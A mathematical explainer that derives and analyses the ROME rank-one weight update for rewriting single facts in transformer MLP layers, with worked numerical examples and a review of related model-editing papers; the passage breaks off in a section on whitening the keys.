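# The closed-form rank-one update for writing a key-value pair into an MLP weight matrix

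## What does it mean to treat an MLP layer as a memory of keys and values?

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a method for changing a single fact in a trained language model by adding a correction to one of its weight matrices. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly as a way to test a hypothesis about where such models keep facts. One of their examples concerns the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle. After the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Seattle". A ROME edit ties the tower to Paris instead. It replaces a matrix W in one layer with Ŵ = W + Δ, where

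Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / s

and it leaves every other weight in the model alone.

In this formula, k* is the vector that represents the Space Needle inside the layer, and v* is the vector that the layer should now return for it. The residual r = v* − Wk* is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. C is a matrix of statistics about the vectors that normally pass through the layer, and the number s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* scales the change so that Δk* equals r. Because Δ is a column vector times a row vector, its rows are all multiples of the same row. Such a matrix is called "rank-one", which gives the method its name. In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10.2 million entries, but Δ is determined by only 8,000 numbers (1,600 for the column and 6,400 for the row). The complete edit, including the search for v*, takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

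Understanding the formula requires some background on what W does in the model and on the older idea that a matrix can serve as a memory.

### The two matrices of an MLP

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, which represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A Hugging Face configuration file for a model derived from GPT-2 XL lists 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so each token's vector has 1,600 numbers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward layer, adds the result of a computation on that vector alone.

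The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. If x is the token's representation after a normalization step, the output is

m = W σ(Wᵢₙ x).

The first matrix, Wᵢₙ, turns 1,600 numbers into 6,400, the usual fourfold expansion in transformers. The function σ then acts on each of the 6,400 separately, and the second matrix, W, brings the result back down to 1,600. In ROME, the key k is the vector σ(Wᵢₙx) and the value v is the product Wk. (The "keys" and "values" in attention modules are unrelated.) ROME edits W and leaves Wᵢₙ unchanged. Key length varies with the model. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) gives a length of 16,384 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model often used in editing experiments.

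Splitting the MLP at the key is useful because the remaining computation is linear. Changing W by Δ changes the output for a key k by exactly Δk, which makes an exact formula for the edit possible. Many implementations also add a fixed bias vector after W, which Meng and colleagues leave out of their equations, but the bias doesn't affect this change. A change to Wᵢₙ would have to pass through σ, so its effect would have no such simple form.

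### Storing pairs in a matrix

In 1972 two papers described how a matrix could hold associations between patterns. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, modelled one group of neurons that projects to another. When a pattern of activity in the first group coincides with a pattern in the second, each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Anderson showed that presenting the first pattern again then brings back the second, plus a calculable amount of noise from the other pairs in the same connections. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, wrote the same kind of rule as a matrix. In the notation used here, and leaving out a scaling constant, it is

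W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, so even in this earliest version, writing a new pair into the memory means adding a rank-one matrix to it. Reading means multiplying by a key:

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼᵀkⱼ) + the sum, over all other pairs i, of vᵢ(kᵢᵀkⱼ).

The first bracket is the squared length of the key. The remaining brackets measure how much the key overlaps with each of the others. If the keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are at right angles, then the first bracket equals one, the rest are zero, and the matrix returns vⱼ exactly. If the keys overlap, the output also includes the other values in proportion to the overlap, an effect that Kohonen called crosstalk.

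A toy case shows how bad this can get, and also that it is avoidable. Take two keys of two numbers each, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, but their inner product is 0.6, so the sum above returns v₁ + 0.6v₂ for the first key. If v₁ encodes "Seattle" and v₂ encodes "Chicago", the first key yields Seattle with a good deal of Chicago mixed in. Now consider a different matrix,

W = v₁(1, −0.75) + v₂(0, 1.25).

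The row vector (1, −0.75) has inner product 1 with k₁ and 0 with k₂, while (0, 1.25) has inner product 0 with k₁ and 1 with k₂. The matrix built from these row vectors returns both values exactly even though the keys overlap, so the earlier error came from using the keys themselves as the row vectors.

Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) gave a general method for perfect recall that works whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others, even if they are not orthogonal. At most 6,400 vectors of 6,400 numbers can be independent, but a language model produces a key for every token of every text it processes. With that many keys, there is generally no matrix that gets every pair right, so it makes sense to minimize the total error instead.

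To state this compactly, put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the corresponding values as the columns of V. Exact storage would mean WK = V. Failing that, one looks for WK ≈ V by minimizing ‖WK − V‖², the sum over all pairs of the squared distance between Wkᵢ and vᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (WK − V)Kᵀ = 0, or

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

These are the normal equations of least squares. If KKᵀ is invertible, their only solution is W = VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹. In this case, Kᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of K, written K⁺, so W = VK⁺. The pseudoinverse exists even when KKᵀ is not invertible. VK⁺ is then still a best fit, but other matrices fit equally well.

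The earlier memories are special cases. When the keys are orthonormal, K⁺ equals Kᵀ, so VK⁺ reduces to VKᵀ, the 1972 sum of products. For the two overlapping keys above, K⁺ is the ordinary inverse of K, with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The product KKᵀ is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which the ROME formula calls C. For GPT-2 XL, C is 6,400 by 6,400 regardless of the number of keys.

Kohonen's theory describes how to build a memory from scratch, whereas editing starts with a finished W and aims to overwrite one pair while disturbing the others as little as possible. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited image-generating networks this way, in one case to put hats on generated horses. They found that the best correction is a rank-one matrix whose row vector is a multiple of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The layers they edited apply nonlinear steps after the matrix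 multiplication, so they searched for the column vector numerically. In a transformer MLP, nothing nonlinear follows W before the output, so Meng and colleagues could solve for the column vector in closed form too.

Applying this to GPT-2 XL requires assuming that pretraining has left W at the least-squares solution for some unknown keys and values. Training adjusts all of the model's weights together to predict text, and no step of it minimizes ‖WK − V‖² for a list of facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduces MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts, makes this assumption explicitly. ROME's derivation starts from it too.

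### The other key-value view, one neuron at a time

In work on transformers, "key-value memory" often has a different meaning from the one used here. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) treats each hidden neuron in the MLP as a separate memory. The neuron's key is its row of the first matrix, a fixed set of weights that detects a pattern in the input. Its value is the corresponding column of the second matrix. The neuron's activation measures how strongly the input matches the pattern, and the MLP's output is the sum of the values weighted by these activations.

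Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes" or fragments about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. When they converted each value into a prediction of the next word, the prediction matched the word that followed the neuron's top fragment in up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers and almost never in the lower ones. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but most values still can't be interpreted this directly.

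The two pictures describe the same arithmetic, since Wk is by definition the sum of W's columns weighted by the entries of k, but they differ in what they call a key and what they count as one memory. Geva and colleagues use "key" for a set of weights, and GPT-2 XL would have 6,400 of these keys in each layer. In ROME, a key is a whole pattern of 6,400 activations that changes with the input, so one memory can involve every neuron at once. Some of Geva and colleagues' measurements suggest that the whole pattern matters. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

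The two views lead to different edits. Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method that follows the per-neuron view, selects about ten or fewer of an MLP's thousands of neurons and changes only the weights attached to them. ROME's Δ changes each column of W in proportion to the matching entry of C⁻¹k*. None of these entries is zero in general, so the edit generally changes every column. Both views remain in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the per-neuron view, while *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a line of theoretical work that models transformer weights as outer products of nearly orthogonal vectors, which is very close to Kohonen's construction.

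Whether models recall facts through their MLPs seems to depend on the model. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, obscured the subject's name with random noise, and then restored selected internal activations to see which ones brought the right answer back. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs over a run of middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a similar dependence on early MLP layers for most GPT-family models and for LLaMA 3.1-8B. However, blocking the early attention layers markedly impaired recall in LLaMA 3.2-3B and most Qwen models. The algebra of the update holds for any matrix, but there is less reason to expect an MLP matrix to be the right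 one to edit in models like these.

There is also evidence that an MLP can store facts for a transformer when it is designed to. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) placed purpose-built MLPs in small transformers and scored above 99% on a measure of whether the facts come from the MLP rather than the attention weights. The task was synthetic and required changes to the architecture, including removing residual connections, so the result is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces.

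### Choosing k* and v*, and scoring the result

Applying the formula to the Space Needle requires the pair (k*, v*). To get k*, Meng and colleagues run the model on text that ends with the subject's name and record the 6,400 activations at the name's last token, in layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. These activations depend on the preceding words, so the researchers average them over a set of short random prefixes (50 in the main method description, 20 in the implementation appendix). They find v* by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the loss penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", because the key identifies only the subject, so the new value has to encode the tower's other properties along with its new location. No weights change during this search.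 The derivation and analysis of the update take both vectors as given.

For measuring how well an edit works, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement for its object, and the model usually starts out finding the false object less likely. A record also includes two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about neighboring subjects that share the original object. If the edited fact is the location of the Eiffel Tower, the neighbors might include the Louvre. The three main scores all compare two probabilities after the edit, that of the new object and that of the original one:

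- The efficacy score is the percentage of edits for which the new object is more probable than the original on the edit's own prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same percentage on the rewordings.
- The neighborhood score is the percentage of neighboring prompts for which the original object is still the more probable, as it should be.

A summary score takes the harmonic mean of the three, so one poor result lowers it sharply. These tests are fairly lenient, since the new object only has to be more probable than the original and need not be the model's top prediction. The unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2 on efficacy, 24.7 on paraphrase and 78.1 on neighborhood, so a neighborhood score in the high seventies means that an edit has done little harm to similar subjects. Some papers also report results on zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark where efficacy requires the new object to be the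 model's top prediction. Its specificity test is less demanding because it checks a randomly chosen unrelated fact, and Meng and colleagues found that it barely detects the damage an edit does to neighboring subjects.

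## How is the rank-one formula derived, and what must be assumed?

The ROME formula solves a constrained least-squares problem. Many matrices return the new value v* for the key k*. Among them, Meng and colleagues look for the one with the smallest total error on the pairs that the layer already stores:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*.

The columns of K are the old keys and the columns of V are the old values. Meng and colleagues present their derivation as a review of the known solution to a classical type of problem. The derivation assumes that the weight matrix W is already the least-squares optimum for K and V, which is hard to verify and probably isn't true in any strong sense. However, a slightly different problem gives the same formula without this assumption.

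### The derivation, line by line

In GPT-2 XL the constraint Ŵk* = v* amounts to 1,600 equations, one for each number in v*. The standard tool for minimizing under such equations is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which introduces one unknown number per equation. Collect these unknowns in a column vector Λ and define

L(Ŵ, Λ) = ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*).

The factor ½ is there only to keep the derivative tidy. At the solution, the derivative of L with respect to every entry of Ŵ is zero. The squared error contributes (ŴK − V)Kᵀ to this derivative. The constraint contributes −Λk*ᵀ, because ΛᵀŴk* is the sum of ΛᵢŴᵢⱼk*ⱼ over all rows i and columns j, so its derivative with respect to the entry Ŵᵢⱼ is Λᵢk*ⱼ. Setting the total to zero gives

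ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

(In the published appendix, the line that expands the squared error lacks a trace, so it subtracts a number from a matrix. The derivative on the next line is nevertheless correct.)

Here the assumption comes in. If W is already the best least-squares fit to K and V, it satisfies the normal equations, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting these from the line above removes V altogether:

(Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = Λk*ᵀ, or ΔC = Λk*ᵀ.

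Now suppose that C has an inverse and multiply both sides by it on the right. Since C is symmetric, k*ᵀC⁻¹ is the same row vector as (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and therefore

Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Only Λ is still unknown, and the constraint supplies it. The edited matrix has to return v*, so

v* = Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = Wk* + Λs,

which means that Λ = (v* − Wk*)/s = r/s. Putting this back into the expression for Δ gives the formula, Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/s.

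Multiplying Δ by k* gives r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*/s = r, so Ŵk* = Wk* + r = v*. If C is invertible, the divisor s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is positive for every nonzero key. This is because xᵀCx = ‖Kᵀx‖² is never negative and, when C is invertible, is zero only when x is zero. C⁻¹ then has the same property.

For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix and let the old keys be (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. W maps the key k* = (1, 1) to (1, 1), but the wanted value is (1, 2). The residual r is then (0, 1), C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1) and s is 1.25. Dividing C⁻¹k* by s gives the row vector (0.2, 0.8), so Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), and Ŵ has the rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.8). Ŵ maps k* to the wanted value, (1, 2).

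As a side effect, the edit changes the output for the old key (2, 0) from (2, 0) to (2, 0.4), and the output for (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0, 1.8). The squared changes add up to 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Every other matrix that returns (1, 2) for k* produces a larger total.

A bias vector b after W doesn't change the derivation as long as both terms in r include the bias or both exclude it. If v* is the target output of the whole layer, including the bias, then r must be v* minus the whole current output, Wk* + b. Subtracting only Wk* would make the edited output overshoot v* by b. In the ROME code of EasyEdit, a knowledge-editing toolkit, the function *compute v* records the layer's input and output on the edit's prompt, subtracts that output from the target, and divides the difference by the dot product of the recorded input and the row vector. The target and the recorded output both include the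 bias, so it cancels.

### Why the answer has rank one, and why it is the only answer

The problem allows Δ to be any matrix of the right size, and a full-rank Δ would be acceptable if it gave a smaller error. The solution has rank one because the constraint contains a single key.

Each row of W produces one number of the output, so the squared error is a sum with one term per row, and the constraint gives each row one equation. The problem therefore splits into 1,600 separate problems, each with 6,400 unknowns and one equation. All of them have the same keys K and the same k*, so every row changes in the same direction, C⁻¹k*. The change to row i is rᵢ/s times this vector, which makes Δ a rank-one matrix. With a second key in the constraint, each row would have a second equation and could also change in a second direction, so the rank of Δ could rise to two.

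Setting a derivative to zero finds a stationary point, which in general need not be a minimum. In this case it is, and the proof also settles uniqueness. Take any other matrix that satisfies the constraint and write it as Ŵ + E. Both matrices return v* for k*, so Ek* = 0. Its error on the old pairs is

‖(Ŵ + E)K − V‖² = ‖ŴK − V‖² + ‖EK‖² + 2⟨ŴK − V, EK⟩,

where ⟨A, B⟩ means the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term equals 2⟨(ŴK − V)Kᵀ, E⟩. By the derivative condition, (ŴK − V)Kᵀ is Λk*ᵀ, so the term comes to 2ΛᵀEk*, which is zero. Moving from Ŵ to any other admissible matrix thus raises the error by exactly ‖EK‖². When C is invertible, this is positive unless E is zero.

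If C is not invertible, the solution may not be unique. At least one direction x in the space of keys is then orthogonal to every old key, and adding any column vector times xᵀ to the matrix leaves all the old outputs unchanged. If k* is also orthogonal to every such x, these additions don't change its output either, so there are infinitely many solutions. If k* has a component along some such x, a change along x alone can make the whole edit without changing the old outputs. That solution is unique if x is the only direction orthogonal to all the old keys. If there are two or more independent directions like this, there are again infinitely many solutions. A solution exists in every case, but the formula doesn't apply because it contains C⁻¹.

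### Where the formula came from

Bau and colleagues posed the constrained problem two years before ROME, in their work on image generators. They started with a broader objective that let all the generator's weights change, rewarded agreement with a few hand-edited images, and penalized perceptible changes to the images generated from other inputs. With so many free weights, the network quickly overfitted to the edited examples. So they restricted the change to a single layer and measured the damage on that layer's outputs instead of on finished images, two choices that ROME adopted.

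A convolutional layer fits the matrix picture once one reshapes its weights. In an example that Bau and colleagues give, a key is the list of 512 numbers at one location of the image, and a value is the list of 2,304 numbers that the layer produces in response, covering a patch of three by three locations. For the linear part of such a layer, they set up the constrained problem and derived

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

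by the same steps as above, including the use of the normal equations for W. They stressed that the exact constraint confines the change in the weights to one direction, C⁻¹k*. This direction depends only on the overall statistics of the keys and on the key being edited. No stored value enters it, and the new value v* doesn't either, since v* affects only Λ. One computation of C therefore serves every later edit to the same layer.

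Because of the nonlinear steps in their layers, they kept this direction and searched numerically for the Λ that brings the layer's actual output closest to v*. Their appendix does treat the linear case, though. With u = C⁻¹k*, the constraint and the update rule together form one linear system,

[ Ŵ Λ ] · [ I k* ; −uᵀ 0 ] = [ W v* ],

where the semicolon separates the two block rows of the middle matrix. Inverting that matrix gives Ŵ and Λ at once. Its determinant is s, so the inverse exists whenever s is not zero.

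Meng and colleagues reproduce this system in ROME's appendix and solve it by substitution, which yields r/s. The 2020 paper already contained the problem, the direction and the linear system for Λ. ROME's additions to the mathematics were the explicit fraction and a kind of layer to which the linear case actually applies.

The experiments on image generators offer some evidence about the value of restricting the update's direction. In one, Bau and colleagues made a rank-one change to a generator of church images so that trees would replace domes, then examined 10,000 images. The edit turned 48.65% of dome pixels into trees. Outside the domes, the edited images differed from the originals by 0.03 on a measure of perceptual distance where zero means no difference. When they optimized the same layer without restricting the direction, fewer dome pixels changed (41.32%) and the distance outside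 the domes rose to 0.45. However, the unrestricted version had no term for preserving other outputs, so the comparison shows that confining the change helps a great deal, but not that C⁻¹k* is better than other directions.

### Is W really a least-squares memory?

The derivation uses a fact about the history of W in only one place, the subtraction of the normal equations. In expanded form, the assumption is

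(V − WK)Kᵀ = 0.

V − WK holds the layer's errors on the stored pairs. The equation requires that, for each output entry and each key entry, the product of the output's error and the key entry sums to zero over all pairs, which can happen even when the errors are large. If any of these sums were not zero, some change to W would reduce the total squared error, and W would not be the least-squares solution.

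The assumption makes the objective split into two parts. Since ŴK − V is the sum of ΔK and WK − V,

‖ŴK − V‖² = ‖ΔK‖² + ‖WK − V‖² + 2⟨ΔK, WK − V⟩.

The cross term equals 2⟨Δ, (WK − V)Kᵀ⟩, and the assumption makes this zero. What remains is a version of Pythagoras' theorem:

‖ŴK − V‖² = ‖ΔK‖² + ‖WK − V‖².

The second term on the right is W's error before the edit, which does not depend on Ŵ. Minimizing the error on the stored pairs therefore means minimizing ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs for the old keys.

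Without the assumption, the cross term stays and the problem has a different solution. Let W_LS = VKᵀC⁻¹ be the true least-squares matrix for K and V, and let D = W_LS − W be the distance that W still has to go to reach it. Solving the derivative condition and the constraint again, this time without the subtraction, gives

Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/s + D(I − k*(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/s).

The first part is the ROME formula. The second part maps k* to zero, so it contributes nothing to the edit. It moves W towards the least-squares optimum as far as the constraint allows, and its rank can be as high as that of D, up to 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. When r is zero, meaning the layer already returns the wanted value, solving the problem as stated would still change the matrix, because fitting V better is part of the objective.

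In the small example, suppose the stored value for the key (0, 1) is (0.5, 1) but W returns (0, 1), while the other old pair is correct. W is then not the least-squares solution, and the ROME formula is no longer optimal for the stated problem. The exact solution is the rank-two Δ with rows (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), which leaves a total squared error of 1.00 against the stored values, compared with 1.05 for ROME. But the exact solution also changes the layer's existing outputs more, with a total squared change of 0.85 compared with 0.80 for ROME, because it repairs part of an old mistake unrelated to the edit. ROME's answer is therefore better for someone who wants to change one fact and leave the rest of the model alone.

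It's hard to say how far a trained model departs from the assumption, mainly because nobody has the list of stored pairs. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, note that the stored keys are inaccessible because pretraining is opaque. The stored values are inaccessible for the same reason. Their derivation of the MEMIT update still starts by assuming that W satisfies the normal equations, as does the one in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), so the assumption appears to be standard.

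*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the constrained problem with keys and values taken from the initial weights. If this means that V is whatever W now returns for K, then V = WK, the error is zero for every pair, and the normal equations hold automatically. Assuming that W satisfies them is then harmless, but it implies nothing about what the model learned in training.

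There is a more substantial defence of the least-squares assumption, but it is limited. For a matrix inside a larger network, the gradient of the training loss with respect to W is a sum of terms gkᵀ, one for each token, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output at that token. If training ran until this sum was zero, W would satisfy the normal equations for one particular set of values V, obtained by moving each current output a step in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models generally stop training before that point, and many train with weight decay, which moves the point where training would settle. Even if the sum did reach zero, the columns of V would be slightly improved versions of the layer's current outputs, so this wouldn't show that W is a memory whose entries are facts about the world.

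### Preserving outputs instead of stored values

The simplest way out is to drop V from the problem. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write ROME's objective as

minimize ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*,

where the columns of K₀ are the keys whose outputs the edit should preserve. They call the quantity to be minimized the preservation term and the constraint the memorization term. Their aim was to bring ROME and MEMIT under one objective, but for a single edit the change also removes the assumption about W.

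The derivation becomes a step shorter. Since ŴK₀ − WK₀ is just ΔK₀, and the constraint is the same as Δk* = r, the Lagrangian is

½‖ΔK₀‖² − Λᵀ(Δk* − r).

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, where C is now K₀K₀ᵀ. The original derivation reached the same equation by subtracting the normal equations, so the remaining steps and the final formula are identical. This derivation works for any matrix W, including a badly trained one, and doesn't use V.

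This changes what K stands for. In the original problem, K is the set of keys that the layer memorized in training. That set is unknown, so Meng and colleagues have to estimate C from Wikipedia text. In the preservation problem, K₀ contains whatever keys the person making the edit chooses to protect, and a sample of Wikipedia is a legitimate choice, though perhaps not the best one for every purpose. If the layer returns a poor value for an old key, the preservation objective penalizes any change to that value, whereas the original objective would have rewarded an improvement.

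*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had derived much the same result a year earlier, in an appendix, by another route. It starts from an edit of the form Δ = abᵀ. The constraint requires a to be a multiple of r, so the two vectors can be rescaled to give a = r and bᵀk* = 1. The second equation is the only condition on b, which has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL, and every b that satisfies it carries out the edit on k* equally well.

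To choose among them, the appendix treats the layer's keys x as normally distributed with mean zero and second-moment matrix C, and minimizes the total variance of what the edit adds to the output. That variance is ‖r‖²bᵀCb. Minimizing bᵀCb subject to bᵀk* = 1 gives b = C⁻¹k*/s, which is ROME's row vector.

This version shows clearly that the constraint determines the column and the goal of preserving other outputs determines the row. It assumes the rank-one form, and it also assumes that keys are normally distributed with mean zero, which real keys are not. Neither assumption is necessary. The row-by-row argument above derives the rank-one form. The average of (bᵀx)² equals bᵀCb for any random vector x whose second-moment matrix is C, so replacing the variance with the average squared change removes the need for a normal distribution or a zero mean.

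### What the formula still requires

C must be invertible. It is a sum of terms kkᵀ, so it has an inverse exactly when the preserved keys include as many linearly independent vectors as a key has entries. For GPT-2 XL that means 6,400 independent keys, and Gupta and colleagues note that editors in practice preserve far more keys than this. The EasyEdit code relies on this condition because its function *compute u* inverts the estimated C without adding a term to guard against a singular matrix.

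An invertible matrix C can still be so close to singular that small errors in its entries produce large errors in C⁻¹k*. In their analysis of long series of edits, Liu and colleagues therefore make the stronger assumption that xᵀE[kkᵀ]x is at least α for every unit vector x, where α is a fixed positive number.

The derivation also treats the old keys as fixed while W changes. This is exactly right for an edit to a single layer, because the keys for any given text are computed before the multiplication by W and so don't depend on it. Keys in later layers do change, but the objective doesn't include them.

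The remaining assumption, that the edited model will behave much as it did before if the preservation term is small, is harder to check. This term measures harm by the total squared length of the changes in one layer's output. Later layers might be very sensitive to changes in some directions and insensitive to changes in others, but squared length weights all directions equally.

Giving more weight to sensitive output directions would not change the update. Suppose we replace the squared length of each change Δk with (Δk)ᵀM(Δk) for some positive definite matrix M. The derivative condition becomes MΔC = Λk*ᵀ, so Δ = M⁻¹Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The constraint then forces M⁻¹Λ to equal r/s, which gives the same Δ as before. The constraint determines the column vector, so only the row vector depends on the objective. Bau and colleagues made a related remark, that the form of the update is insensitive to the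 column space of W, when they justified using the direction C⁻¹k* in layers with nonlinear steps.

The derivation holds only if M is the same for every token. In a real network M would vary, since the same change in the output might be harmless in one context and decisive in another. If M differs between keys, this simple solution no longer applies, and the best Δ generally has a higher rank.

The total ‖ΔK₀‖² also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. It can be the same for a tiny change spread over a million tokens and a large change concentrated on a handful of subjects that resemble the edited one. Most people would consider the concentrated change worse, because the model now gets some facts about those subjects wrong.

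A little direct evidence suggests that the edit's side effects within a prompt are harmless. The appendix to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* compares two interventions on GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts from CounterFact. The first replaces part of the hidden activations only at the last token of the subject's name and leaves the weights alone. The second is a rank-one edit constructed to produce the same MLP output at that token. The edit acts on every token in the prompt, so the results should differ if its effects on the other tokens mattered. The two interventions gave closely matching results, both in the gap between the scores of the original and substituted objects and in how often the model produced the substituted object. This supports the assumption for other tokens in the same prompt, but the test can't detect damage to prompts about other subjects.

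## What does the inverse second-moment matrix do to the update?

A ROME edit works on its own key even without C. If the identity matrix replaces C in the formula, the row vector becomes k*ᵀ/‖k*‖², and the edited matrix still returns exactly v* for k*. C matters for every other key, because multiplying by its inverse gives the edit with the smallest total effect on the outputs that should stay the same.

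The earlier example had old keys (2, 0) and (0, 1) and k* = (1, 1). If the wanted value is now v* = (2, 1), then r is (1, 0). C, s and the row vector don't depend on the wanted value, so C still has the diagonal entries 4 and 1, s is still 1.25, and the row vector is still (0.2, 0.8). With the identity in place of C, the row vector is (0.5, 0.5). Because r is (1, 0), both edits change only the first number of any output, so we can compare the edits by comparing these two rows.

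### The disturbance and its minimum

An edit changes the output for a stored key kᵢ by Δkᵢ. The sum of the squared lengths of these changes is the total disturbance:

‖ΔK‖² = tr(ΔKKᵀΔᵀ) = tr(ΔCΔᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The individual keys drop out, so anyone who has C can compute the disturbance of any edit without a list of what the layer stores. Some later methods start from this expression. *AnyEdit++* (2026), for instance, includes tr(ΔCΔᵀ) as a penalty in its objective.

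There is a floor under this cost. Let C^(1/2) be the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is C, and C^(−1/2) its inverse. Any edit that returns v* satisfies

r = Δk* = (ΔC^(1/2)) (C^(−1/2)k*).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of a matrix times a vector is at most the sum of the matrix's squared entries times the squared length of the vector. Here the first factor is tr(ΔCΔᵀ) and the second is k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = s, so ‖r‖² ≤ tr(ΔCΔᵀ) · s. Any edit that returns v* must therefore disturb the stored outputs by at least ‖r‖²/s. Substituting the ROME formula into tr(ΔCΔᵀ) gives exactly ‖r‖²/s, so ROME achieves this minimum.

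In the example, ‖r‖²/s is 1/1.25 = 0.80, which matches the total found earlier. The identity version changes the outputs for (2, 0) and (0, 1) by 1 and 0.5. Its total squared change is 1.25, about 56% more than 0.80.

The minimum disturbance is small when r is small or s is large, and s is large when k* has a substantial component in a direction where the stored keys have only small components. If k* is itself one of the stored keys, the edit has to change the output for that key by r, so the disturbance is at least ‖r‖² and s can't exceed 1.

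### Why the rare directions carry the edit

In the example, k* is (1, 1), so the constraint requires the two entries of the row vector to add up to 1. If the row is (b₁, b₂), the disturbance is 4b₁² + b₂². At (0.5, 0.5), a small increase in b₁ adds four times as much disturbance as the same increase in b₂, so shifting a small amount from b₁ to b₂ reduces the total disturbance. The disturbance is smallest at (0.2, 0.8), where a small increase in either entry adds the same amount.

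The same trade-off applies in 6,400 dimensions, once one describes keys by their components along the eigenvectors of C. These are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue λᵢ of each is the sum of the squared components of all stored keys along it. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of length one, the component of C⁻¹k* along it is

(uᵢᵀk*) / λᵢ.

Each direction contributes to the row vector in proportion to the edited key's component along it, divided by how heavily the stored keys already use it. *ManiEdit* (2026) derives the same ratio for a related update that writes the new pair approximately. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes C as a measure of "memory density" and its inverse as a reweighting of directions by how safe they are to edit. It presents ROME as the edit that causes the least disturbance,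 and derives it by minimizing ‖ΔK‖² directly, as Gupta and colleagues did. The practical aim, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), is to keep the edit from firing on unrelated inputs.

The common summary that the edit avoids directions that are frequent in ordinary text is roughly right, but it leaves out the length of the keys. Each eigenvalue adds up squared components, so it depends on the keys' lengths as well as their number. In the example, each stored key occurs once, and changing the weights along the first direction alters the stored outputs more only because (2, 0) is twice as long as (0, 1).

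How much C can save depends on how uneven its eigenvalues are. The identity version costs more than the ROME edit by the factor

(k*ᵀCk*)(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) / ‖k*‖⁴.

If k* is an eigenvector of C, this factor is 1 and the two edits coincide. Otherwise it is larger, up to a maximum of (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the largest eigenvalue of C divided by the smallest (Kantorovich's inequality). For κ = 4 the maximum is 1.5625, which the example attains. For κ = 10,000 the maximum is about 2,500, though the factor for a given key may be much smaller.

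### Whitening

Another way to understand the formula is to whiten the keys, a change of units that replaces each key k with k̃ = C^(−1/2)k. The second-moment matrix of the new keys is C^(−1/2)CC^(−1/2) = I, so no direction is used more heavily than any other. To leave the layer's outputs unchanged, the edit must become Δ̃ = ΔC^(1/2), because then Δ̃k̃ = Δk.

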